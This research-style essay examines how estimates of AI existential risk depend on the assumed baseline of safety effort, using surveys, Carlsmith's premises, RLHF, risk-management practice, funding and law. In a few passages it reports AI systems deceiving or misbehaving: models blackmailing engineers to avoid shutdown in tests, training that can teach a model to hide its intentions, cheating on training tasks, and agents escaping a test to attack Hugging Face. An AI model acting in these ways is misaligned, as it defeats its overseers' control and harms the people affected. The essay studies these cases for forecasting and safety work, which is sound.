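| Within 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| At any time, with no further work or investment from people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality | 25% | 32% |

The bottom row uses an excluded-group baseline, much like the one Shah described in 2019. If respondents had left this community's work out of their answer to the bare question, the top and bottom rows should have been about the same. They differ, so most respondents seem to have counted that work. However, seeing the explicit condition in the same questionnaire may have drawn their attention to the difference, and people who are asked only the bare question don't have that prompt.

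Clarke also told respondents to assume no other important changes between the imagined world and ours. This could mean that companies and governments do exactly what they would have done anyway, or that they respond to the missing work as they normally would, by taking over some of it. The second reading implies a lower risk.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) stated a different condition. In March 2026, Harvard physics teacher Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked the general AI Impacts question but told people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Before the talk, the 89 people who completed both surveys gave a median in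 the 40–60% range and a mean of 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' mean. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the added sentence may have pushed answers up. The audience's decision to attend a talk with that title may have done so too. Since everyone received the sentence, nobody can tell how much of the difference it caused. The sentence also doesn't specify how much safety work companies do on their own, which they could do without external intervention.

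*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent survey to name a baseline. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The researchers recruited 272 experts and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated 24 risks over the next five years under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organizations and governments continue their existing practices but add no further measures specific to AI risk. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to address the risks.

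The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% under business as usual and about 12% with mitigations. For AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, the corresponding estimates were about 17% and 9%. These figures aren't comparable to the extinction estimates, because "catastrophic" here includes a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

The baseline is also imprecise, because "business as usual" could mean either a frozen-effort or a trend baseline, as it could when Ord used the phrase. Saeri and colleagues kept the descriptions short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a percentage of national income, would anchor people on a number they couldn't interpret. They concede that different experts may have imagined different policies. They also didn't ask which scenario the experts expected, so the study gives two conditional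 estimates but no all-things-considered one.

### Risk from too little research

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and other organizations, and 44 replied. Both questions were about the chance that the future will be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been. One was about a loss caused by "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the median answer was 20%, with a mean of about 30%. The other was about a loss caused by "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended", and the median answer was 30%, with a mean of about 40%.

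In his notes on the research question, Bensinger told respondents to compare our future with that of a similar world that makes a huge research effort. His example was ten thousand top researchers, running as emulated human minds, who work together for 200 subjective years well before anyone builds AGI. Readers can easily mistake this for a question about what happens if nobody does more research. An answer of 20% means a 20% chance that the future goes badly and that such an effort would have prevented it. Someone who expected certain disaster and thought that no amount of research could help should have answered 0%.

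Respondents' comments are a rare record of what they assumed. One pictured research that was "much better" rather than ideal. Another answered 15%, assuming the researchers would hand over a blueprint that the people building AGI might ignore, but would have answered about 30% if the researchers had built the system themselves. A third pointed out that a civilization willing to wait for so much research would already have removed most of the danger by waiting. A commenter on *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, a forum thread for predicting the results, doubted that the ten thousand researchers would stick to technical work, since they would soon find that the biggest remaining problems were in politics and philosophy.

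The intentions question caused similar trouble. One respondent asked whether to compare a world where AI does what its deployers want with "the default", or with a world that makes a serious effort at alignment. These respondents were specialists and had explanatory notes. The AI researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey had less reason to think about such distinctions.

### "On the current margin"

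The summit organizers also asked whether, "on the current margin", the community working on existential risk should devote more or fewer resources to various problems. Answers ranged from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The mean was +0.78 for people using AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state, and −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI. The organizers called the negative score perhaps the most surprising result. That score came almost entirely from respondents who expect AGI after 2032.

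A commenter found the result unsurprising and attributed it to the question. Some attendees may have assumed that total spending could grow, so they could consistently answer "more" for every problem. Others may have assumed a fixed total, so that more for one problem meant less for another. Suppose the community spends $100 million, including $40 million on misaligned AI. A respondent would like it to spend $150 million, including $50 million on misaligned AI. Spending on misaligned AI would rise by $10 million, but its share would fall from 40% to 33%. The respondent could therefore answer "more" based on the amount or "less" based on the share.

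The −0.14 is therefore weak evidence that attendees want less work on misaligned AI than there is today, since they may only want other work to grow faster. "Current" is also unclear, because it could refer to what the community spends now or to what it will spend under its existing plans. Marginal value depends on the second, because it is the value of adding to the effort that would have happened anyway.

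### Lists of p(doom) figures

Lists of individual estimates omit conditions that people stated. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives one number or range for each of eleven people, from Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% to Yann LeCun at under 0.01%. It says that such estimates depend heavily on what people assume about institutional responses, but it doesn't list each person's assumptions. It also describes the 14.4% mean from the 100-year version of the AI Impacts question as extinction risk, although that question included permanent disempowerment.

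The AI Impacts table at least keeps the conditions. Sorted by probability, some of its rows look like this:

| Person and year | Probability | Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Critch, 2023 | Over 90% | Humanity does not survive 50 years | No major international regulatory effort |
| Andrew Critch, 2023 | 80% | Humanity does not survive 50 years | None |
| Adam Gleave, 2019 | 60–70% | "Significant risk of harm" | No intervention from AI safety efforts |
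| Rohin Shah, 2021 | 33–70% | Extinction | Literally no one tries to address the problems |
| Adam Gleave, 2019 | 30–40% | "Significant risk of harm" | Median safety efforts |
| Adam Gleave, 2019 | 10–20% | "Significant risk of harm" | Best-case safety efforts |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | 10% | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | None |
| Joseph Carlsmith, 2021 | 5% | Existential catastrophe by 2070 | None |

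Shah gives an explicit zero-effort estimate here, which his 2019 interview lacked. His better-known 10% and 5% also appear in the full table. Gleave, another AI safety researcher, gives a complete risk schedule, so anyone looking for "Gleave's p(doom)" could quote 65% or 15% and cite the same page. The table's last column, "Most Recent?", is meant to help, but it combines whether a figure is the person's latest with whether it is their best guess rather than a conditional estimate. Critch's higher figure is marked "No" because it is conditional, while Carlsmith's 5% is marked "No" because he raised it to more than 10% in 2022.

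Aird's database of estimates (2020) puts conditional and unconditional figures on separate sheets, and Shah has entries on both. Aird warns that it is often hard to tell what conditions people are assuming. He left out Gleave's three figures because he couldn't tell whether they meant the chance that harm occurs or the chance that a risk of harm exists. He also noted that Shah's 5% was an opinion "before updating on other people's views". Forum writers often reserve the term "all-things-considered" for estimates made after such updating, so Shah's 5% isn't all-things-considered in their sense, even though it accounts for expected safety effort.

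Carlsmith's 5% has no condition in the table, and the way he calculated it supports this. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* he multiplied the probabilities of six premises, each conditional on the ones before it:

1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced abilities that plan strategically (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
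4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause great damage, such as more than $1 trillion (65%).
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product of Carlsmith's probabilities is about 5.1%. None of his premises assumes that people stop trying to prevent disaster. The third depends partly on how much alignment research people do before 2070, and the fifth on whether they manage to stop the systems once the damage has begun. He gives the fifth premise a 40% probability, which leaves a 60% chance that the systems don't gain permanent control, for example because people successfully correct them.

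Raising the fifth premise to 100%, so that nothing stops the systems after they first cause great damage, would raise the total from 5% to about 12.8%. Late correction accounts for at most that difference, and probably less, since some systems might fail without anyone stopping them. A zero-effort estimate would also need new values for the third and fourth premises. Carlsmith did not address which interventions could lower the risk, so his 5% includes expected effort but doesn't show how much difference that effort makes.

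### Is the ambiguity small beside other disagreements?

Individuals' estimates often differ so much because of their views about AI itself that the baseline hardly matters. A difference in assumed safety effort can't plausibly explain the gap between LeCun's estimate and Yampolskiy's. The wording of questions and the choice of respondents can also have large effects. Clarke's bare question covered every kind of existential catastrophe from AI, including misuse, and had a median of 10%. Bensinger's intentions question covered a narrower set of causes, yet its median was 30%. The samples differed too. Of the 27 people who gave Bensinger an affiliation, 5 worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in Clarke's survey. Clarke's answer form also offered fourteen probabilities below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

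The reply is weaker for averages, because averaging partly cancels out individual disagreements but not a shared misreading. The summit answers had a standard deviation of 24.2 percentage points. If the 59 respondents were a random sample, the typical error in their mean would be about 3 points (24.2 divided by the square root of 59). In Clarke's survey, removing one community's future work raised the mean by 9 points and the median by 15.

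More extreme baselines could make a larger difference. Gleave's estimate falls by about 50 percentage points between no safety effort and the best case, which is more than the range covered by the middle half of the summit answers. If some attendees pictured a world without safety work and others pictured the world they expected, much of their apparent disagreement could come from answering different questions. If nearly all of them assumed the effort they expected, the disagreement is mostly about AI and how people will respond to it. Nobody asked the attendees what they had held fixed, so the published answers are consistent with either explanation.

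## Can a world with no safety effort, or with frozen effort, be described coherently?

Shah and Gleave both gave figures for a world without safety efforts, but describing that world is harder than giving a number for it. One way to test a baseline is to take it literally and ask what else would have to change for it to hold. If little would, a forecaster can set safety effort at the stated level and leave everything else alone. If a lot would, the forecaster has to work out those changes too, and two people who imagine different changes will be estimating the risk in different worlds. Some baselines are incoherent because they require the same thing to be both present and absent.

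Whether a scenario can be described coherently doesn't depend on how likely it is. For example, it is very unlikely that every AI company will dismiss its safety staff tomorrow, but we can describe that event and work out some of its consequences.

### Removing safety from a product

Continued development of language models with zero safety effort is hard to imagine, because the same training can make the models both safer and easier to sell. OpenAI's GPT-3 learned to predict the next word on web pages, which isn't the same as doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI retrained it. Contractors wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of its answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rankings.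 Finally, OpenAI trained GPT-3 further, rewarding it for answers that the reward model scored highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Cotra's fictional company uses a more ambitious version of it.

Contractors preferred the retrained model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred a retrained model less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. When a task required sticking to a supplied text, the retrained model made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful. The training therefore gave customers a better product and reduced some harms. These results don't show whether it lowers the risk of catastrophe, and Cotra argues that such training can teach a model to hide its intentions.

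If RLHF counts as safety effort, a zero-effort world doesn't have it. Cotra points out that ordinary safety training fixes problems that would otherwise make a model unsellable, such as deleting a customer's entire codebase. Without that training, companies would earn less and investors would probably fund less computing power. A forecaster who assumes both zero effort and the current pace of development should therefore explain why customers would still buy the products.

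The commercial effect of RLHF is disputed. In the forum post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, argued that it mattered little to companies' revenue at the time because training on examples of good conversations worked nearly as well. A commenter credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and guessed that ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion of investment into AI. The commenter later called Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which seemed to have been trained without RLHF, economically unviable. Christiano was willing to accept the $10 billion figure, which was 2–5% of the commenter's estimate of total AI investment for the year. He guessed that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, advanced AI would have come one to four weeks later.

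Christiano thinks a world without RLHF would have developed AI almost as fast as ours, because companies would have used a substitute. That substitute would also train models to behave as people want, so a strict zero-effort baseline has to remove it too.

Companies can remove some safety training from a real model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and outside evaluators test versions with and without harmlessness training. A forecaster could coherently ask what would happen if companies released only helpful-only models. This would still be far from zero effort, because helpful-only models have learned to follow instructions. It would also change more than how often models refuse. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that reward models trained for harmlessness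 were better at detecting answers that look helpful but mislead. *Mis-generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning* found that many helpful-only models have side effects, such as agreeing with users' delusions, though these are not inevitable.

Another way to keep the baseline coherent is to define safety work more narrowly. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared dozens of language models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined each model's results into one capability score, then checked how closely scores on safety tests followed it. The capability score captured about 71% of the variation among chat models. Two common tests of whether a model gives answers people prefer, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with the capability score, compared with an average of 67.5% for the capability tests themselves. Ren and colleagues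 therefore propose counting research as AI safety only if measurements can separate its goals from general improvements in capability.

Under this definition, a zero-effort world is easier to describe because RLHF and debugging continue and only the separable research stops. However, a correlation across models shows which properties tend to rise together, not what would happen if a company stopped using a technique. Someone also has to decide how much correlation is too much. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an alignment fund that would pay only for projects whose correlation is below a chosen limit. If the fund lowered its limit, some projects would stop counting as safety work, and a world with "zero" safety work would include them.

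The narrow definition also excludes work that both prevents catastrophes and improves the product. Some alignment work may raise one risk while lowering another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that alignment techniques can make catastrophic misuse more likely, because a system that reliably does what its user wants could help a terrorist. Removing all alignment work could then increase the risk of AI takeover and reduce the risk from terrorists. A forecaster would have to specify the catastrophe before deciding which work to remove.

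### The dispute over "inherent risk"

Risk managers in other fields have a similar problem. Many first assess an organization's inherent risk, which is the risk before any controls, and then its residual risk, which is the risk with controls in place. In *Inherent Risk vs. Residual Risk Explained in 90 Seconds*, Slabotsky describes clients who could not make sense of their current risk without an inherent-risk figure. Their figure turned out to assume that only some of their controls were missing. To remove all of them, they would have had to imagine a company with no locks on its doors that hired people without an interview or a background check. Slabotsky objects that almost any risk looks high in such a company, so the figure is fairly arbitrary.

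Jack Jones, who created the risk model that Slabotsky uses, suggested redefining inherent risk as the current risk with existing controls, and residual risk as what remains after adding new ones. In AI forecasting terms, this would replace a zero-effort baseline with a frozen-effort one. He later accepted that the profession was too attached to the "no controls" definition to abandon it, and proposed a way to measure inherent risk under that definition. For a ransomware attack, an analyst would set the chance of an attack at 100% and the loss at either the value of the whole business or the sum of the worst-case losses. This makes the figure well defined, but only by assuming the worst. An AI forecaster who did the same would set the risk under zero effort at 100% by assumption, so the estimate would contain no information about AI.

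A definition quoted in NIST's glossary entry *Inherent Risk* is less extreme, removing only "direct or focused actions by management" to change the risk's severity. Under this definition, a shop would still have streetlights outside, police and honest customers. The equivalent for AI would remove work aimed at preventing catastrophe but keep ordinary debugging, liability law and customers who complain. That world is coherent and fairly ordinary, similar to Cotra's scenario, though someone still has to judge which actions are "focused".

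Other professionals would rather drop the term. According to *Inherent Risk*, an article from South Africa's institute for risk managers (IRMSA), experts working on the international risk-management standard couldn't agree on a definition. The article proposes keeping "inherent" for dangers that are part of a thing's nature, such as dynamite's tendency to explode, and using "gross risk" for the risk before controls. But the new term still leaves unclear which controls to remove, because the article defines it in one place as the risk if the main controls fail and in another as the risk with all controls removed.

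The UK government's *The Orange Book* (2004), a guide to managing risk in government, gives two reasons for recording inherent risk anyway. An organization needs to know its exposure if its controls fail, and it may be spending money to control a risk that was tolerable from the start. These reasons call for different baselines. A bank that keeps $10 million in a vault could lose all of it to thieves if the lock fails tonight. If the bank had never had a vault, it would probably have kept much less cash in the building. The bank can use the first case to judge how much it relies on the lock, but the second matters more for deciding whether the vault is worth its cost.

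AI companies give their systems more access because they have some ability to monitor them. If all monitoring suddenly failed, the systems would keep that access. If nobody had ever developed monitoring, companies might have been more cautious about granting access. An estimate for "no safety effort" could describe either case, and the sudden failure could well be more dangerous.

### Four ways to freeze effort

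A frozen-effort baseline avoids many of these problems, because today's level of effort exists. But the forecaster still has to decide what stays the same as AI development grows. Suppose companies spend $100 billion a year on capabilities and $1 billion on safety, which pays for 1,000 safety staff at $1 million each, including computing. Of these, 400 apply known methods, such as testing new models and monitoring their use, and 600 look for better methods.

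Capabilities spending then rises tenfold, to $1 trillion. Competition for staff and computing doubles the cost of each safety worker to $2 million. There are also five times as many AI systems to check, so giving each one the same checks as before takes 2,000 people. All these numbers are invented.

| What is frozen | Safety staff | Safety spending | Spending relative to capabilities | What the staff can do |
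|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 500 | $1 billion | 0.1% | Check a quarter of the systems, with no research |
| Headcount | 1,000 | $2 billion | 0.2% | Check half the systems, with no research |
| Methods | 2,000 | $4 billion | 0.4% | Check every system with the old methods |
| Ratio | 5,000 | $10 billion | 1% | Check every system, with 3,000 people left for research |

"Safety effort stays where it is" could describe either the top row or the bottom row, although their safety spending differs by a factor of ten. If methods are frozen, staff doubles and spending quadruples, but nobody learns anything new. If headcount is frozen, the 1,000 people could do some research, but only by checking fewer than half the systems. Few people would describe freezing the ratio as "no additional effort", because it gives the field five times as many researchers as before.

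The ratio also depends on how the forecaster classifies work. If $9 billion of the original $100 billion was spent on RLHF and the forecaster counts it as safety, safety spending was $10 billion against $91 billion for capabilities, a ratio of about 11% rather than 1%. Maintaining 11% would require far more safety spending than maintaining 1%. A forecaster could count papers instead, which can be done without spending data. *Misalignment or misuse?* cites estimates that safety makes up between less than 1% and 2% of AI publications, but companies could keep that share constant while cutting the safety work they never publish.

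A fixed number of safety staff could use AI tools to do more work each year, and safety could still fall further behind capabilities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI may speed up safety research less than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure. It adds that human and institutional responses may not speed up at all.

Faster development also shortens the time researchers have to use each generation of AI systems for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that this time halves if companies replace their systems twice as quickly. A team of 600 researchers can do 1,200 person-years of work on a generation that lasts two years, but only 600 on one that lasts a year. A forecaster could hold constant either the work done per year or the work done per generation, and the second requires twice as many people if the pace doubles.

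None of the four freezes is contradictory, but some require a strange world. Freezing spending in this example would require companies to cut half their safety staff while expanding everything else, and customers to accept systems that get less and less testing.

### Removing people who also build AI

An excluded-group baseline removes only one group's contribution, but it is still hard to describe because people who worry about AI catastrophe have also helped to build the leading AI companies. Elon Musk and Sam Altman had publicly warned about the dangers of advanced AI when they helped found OpenAI in 2015. Open Philanthropy, which made grants to reduce existential risk, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. A group that left OpenAI started Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype founder who had funded work on existential risk for years, led Anthropic's first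 large funding round.

If the people who worried about AI had never done so, the world would have had less safety research, but it might also have had no Anthropic and a different OpenAI. AI might be less advanced, or other companies might have done the same things slightly later. In the RLHF discussion, a participant noted that two of the main ideas behind modern language models had nothing to do with alignment. Language researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design these models use. Alec Radford at OpenAI applied generative pre-training to it, first training a model to predict large amounts of text. But people worried about AI had helped found and fund OpenAI, so Radford's work might have gone differently without them, even if he didn't share their concerns.

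Shah's 2019 scenario avoids much of this history because it keeps the safety field's past work. A version dated December 2026 would still have to account for the people now working in the industry. If everyone worried about AI catastrophe left now, Anthropic would lose many of its leaders and researchers, including people who work on capabilities. That might slow AI development or put a less careful company in the lead.

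The excluded-group question in Clarke's survey ruled out other important changes. Read literally, though, it also removed the group's work on AI capabilities and its investments in AI companies, and losing those could be an important change. Most respondents probably pictured only the safety work disappearing, and the question would have been clearer if it had specified this. In that scenario, the same people would still run companies and train models but would no longer try to prevent catastrophe. This scenario is coherent, and it could be more dangerous than one in which they never entered the field.

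### Laws that stay the same on paper

The existing-rules baseline is the easiest to describe coherently, because a legislature can go for years without passing a law on AI. But a law's effects can change while its text stays the same. For example, a statute might require "adequate" testing before a company releases a model. A regulator with ten inspectors might accept whatever the company submits, while one with two hundred might rerun the tests. After an accident, a court might decide that "adequate" means testing by outsiders.

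Companies also fill in the details of their own obligations. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework sets out how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers "current" procedures, so Anthropic can revise it while both sets of rules stay the same. Some voluntary commitments even call for change. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for catastrophic risks, commits the company to regular testing, and Anthropic expects its assessment methods to evolve with the evidence. If Anthropic develops a stricter test in 2028, it is keeping a 2026 commitment, so a forecaster who assumes no stricter tests has frozen methods as well as rules.

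### When one estimate mixes baselines

A forecaster can describe two baselines clearly and still make the mistake of using both in one calculation. In an invented example, catastrophe requires that developers fail to prevent AI systems from seeking power, and that society fails to stop those systems after the first serious accidents. The forecaster assumes no further safety research and gives the first failure a probability of 80%. For the second, the forecaster assumes that alarmed governments close data centers and pay for emergency research, and estimates 25%. Multiplying the two gives 20%, a figure that assumes no further safety research in one step and emergency research in the other.

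The multiplication is valid only if both probabilities assume the same baseline, B:

P(both failures | B) = P(first | B) × P(second | first, B)

If governments pay for research after early accidents, some of it will probably arrive in time to help developers, so 80% is too high. If there really is no further research, governments won't know how to control the systems they are trying to stop, so 25% is too low. Consistent estimates might look like this:

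| Assumption | Developers fail | Society then fails | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No research and little reaction | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| Research and a strong reaction | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| No research for the first step, a strong reaction for the second | 80% | 25% | 20% |

The 20% falls between the other two figures, but it is not an estimate for either world. The forecaster could make it coherent by specifying when research stops and resumes. If research stops now and resumes only after the first serious accident, developers might fail 80% of the time and governments might still recover in three cases out of four, for a 20% risk overall. But "no further research" would no longer describe this scenario accurately, and the forecaster would have to explain how research that resumed so late could work so well.

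### What an unrealistic baseline can isolate

People often learn from situations that never occur. A physics student can ignore the air to calculate the effect of gravity alone on a falling object. The calculated speed is close enough to be useful for a stone dropped a short distance, because air has little effect on it, but is badly wrong for a feather.

Cotra uses her simplified company in a similar way. She had met machine-learning researchers who thought her scenario was more likely than she did but considered the overall risk much smaller. Arguing about how realistic the scenario was could not have settled that disagreement, but assuming the scenario let her ask them which step of her argument they rejected.

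If her argument is correct, it supports only the conclusion that training a model to behave well while people can check its behavior is not enough to prevent takeover. A company that relies on such training alone would need to add something or find a mistake in the argument. The company she describes doesn't have to exist for this conclusion to hold, but the training must have similar effects in real companies.

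Her argument doesn't provide an overall probability of takeover, and subtracting the risk in the real world from the risk in a simplified one doesn't give the value of safety work. Suppose the risk is 60% in a world without safety work and 20% in the world the forecaster expects. Safety work accounts for the whole 40-point difference only if the worlds are otherwise alike, but a world without it may also have less investment, different companies and fewer AI systems in use.

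Changing one assumption at a time can cause the same problem. Cotra says that if companies race ahead, her assumption of a naive safety effort could be roughly accurate. Someone who keeps the assumption of a race but replaces naive safety effort with careful precautions therefore has to explain how a company under that much pressure would find time for them.

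## What does today's safety effort consist of, and how is it changing?

Far more people and money go into AI safety in December 2026 than in 2022, but AI companies have grown faster. A forecaster who holds safety effort at today's level would include a field of more than a thousand people, well over $1 billion a year in spending, and the first laws written for the most powerful AI models. Very little of this would be included if the forecaster held effort at its 2019 level.

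### Company practice

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson compared the leading companies' investment in safety staff to a rounding error beside the money that goes into making AI more powerful. She estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. About 200 of the 373 worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Mentat objects that the count leaves "safety" undefined.

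The AI safety field had about 600 full-time technical researchers in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022, and about 500 people in areas such as policy and advocacy, up from about 100. These are rough counts based on team pages and publications, and they probably miss company staff who work on safety only part of the time.

The content of the work has changed too, as Anthropic's alignment training shows. In 2025 the company reported that AI models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in tests with fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. Its newest models at the time, the Claude 4 family, were the first whose alignment it had assessed during training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the problem to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations with a user. That training had been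 enough while people mostly used the models for chat, but it didn't prepare them to act on their own with software tools, as the tests required.

The researchers first trained the model on situations much like the tests. Examples of the model behaving well reduced the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of them brought it to about 1%. The researchers then matched that result with one twenty-eighth as much text, using conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice.

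Training on advice is more reassuring because the conversations don't resemble the tests. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the test situations, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. Training on imitations of the tests can therefore hide problems that the tests are meant to find.

Anthropic now combines three kinds of training. It trains the model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and behave) and stories about AI systems that behave well, on conversations that demonstrate good answers to hard questions, and on a variety of simulated tasks. In one experiment, the documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that training on such documents does not protect a model against the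 wider misbehavior that can develop once it learns to cheat on its training tasks.

Claude does some of this safety work itself. It drafted and reviewed the dilemmas for the advice conversations, and rewrote the answers to fit the constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehavior was 19% instead of about 1%.

A freeze dated December 2026 also includes companies' published rules for catastrophic risk, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and their tests of new models before release. Companies publish the results in system cards, and outside evaluators do some of the testing. Anthropic has also agreed to embed evaluators in the company, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which discusses the document the company filed in October before selling shares to the public.

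Some safety measures are only a few months old because they respond to recent accidents. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI then said it was isolating its test environments better, tightening limits on internet access and adding monitoring. A freeze dated June 2026 would leave these measures out.

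### Funding

Philanthropic funding is growing especially fast. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give about $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed about $60 million in 2025 and may direct $350 million in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing in 2025 and may give $250 million in 2026. With smaller funders included, the total rises from about $550 million in 2025 to about $1.8 billion in 2026. Some of this money is counted twice because one funder may give through another. The 2026 figures are also projections. Longview's, for example, is twice the amount it moved in the first half of the year.

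Spending by companies and governments is harder to establish. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* offers rough estimates for 2025:

| Source of money | Spending in 2025 | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI companies | $400–700 million | 40–50% |
| Philanthropy | $150–250 million | 20–30% |
| Governments | $100–200 million | 50–100% |
| Universities | $50–100 million | 15–20% |
| Total | $700 million–1.25 billion | 35–50% |

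These rows define safety broadly. The company row includes RLHF, the government row includes military work, and the university row includes research on fairness. Yet the philanthropy row is less than half the sum of the individual funders' figures, which is $550 million. Using that sum instead raises the 2025 total to about $1.1–1.55 billion. The growth rate for philanthropy also looks far too low for 2026, when funders expect to give more than three times as much as in 2025.

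Funding for AI safety may grow. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, warns of a possible "funding shock" and asks how much of the new money the field could use well. The analysis starts from Nan Ransohoff's estimate of about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Donors can't immediately sell all of these assets, may not spend the proceeds soon, and will give much of the money to other causes.

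### Law

The European Union's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, since August 2, 2025. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks from cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The European Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year, according to Gao (高, 2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

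Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and order companies to reduce risks. It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). On August 24, the Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risks, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

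It is uncertain how strictly the office will use its other powers. An official told Tech Policy Press that the office intends to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The think tank Pour Demain has recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. An existing-rules baseline would allow for that growth.

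California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put most of the duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, use outside assessors, protect unreleased models from theft and respond to serious incidents. Before releasing a model, a developer must publish a report on it, which can be a system card that contains the required information.

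New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York's penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A large developer also breaks New York's law if it fails to follow its own framework, so its promises are legally binding until it revises them.

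A baseline that freezes safety activity as of December 2026 would exclude New York's law because none of its duties has begun, while a baseline that holds existing rules fixed would include it because the legislature has already passed it. Even that inclusion is uncertain, because President Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

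Federal rules for releasing models are formally voluntary. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. A forecaster who read only the order would miss the forced withdrawal, which was the government's most forceful step.

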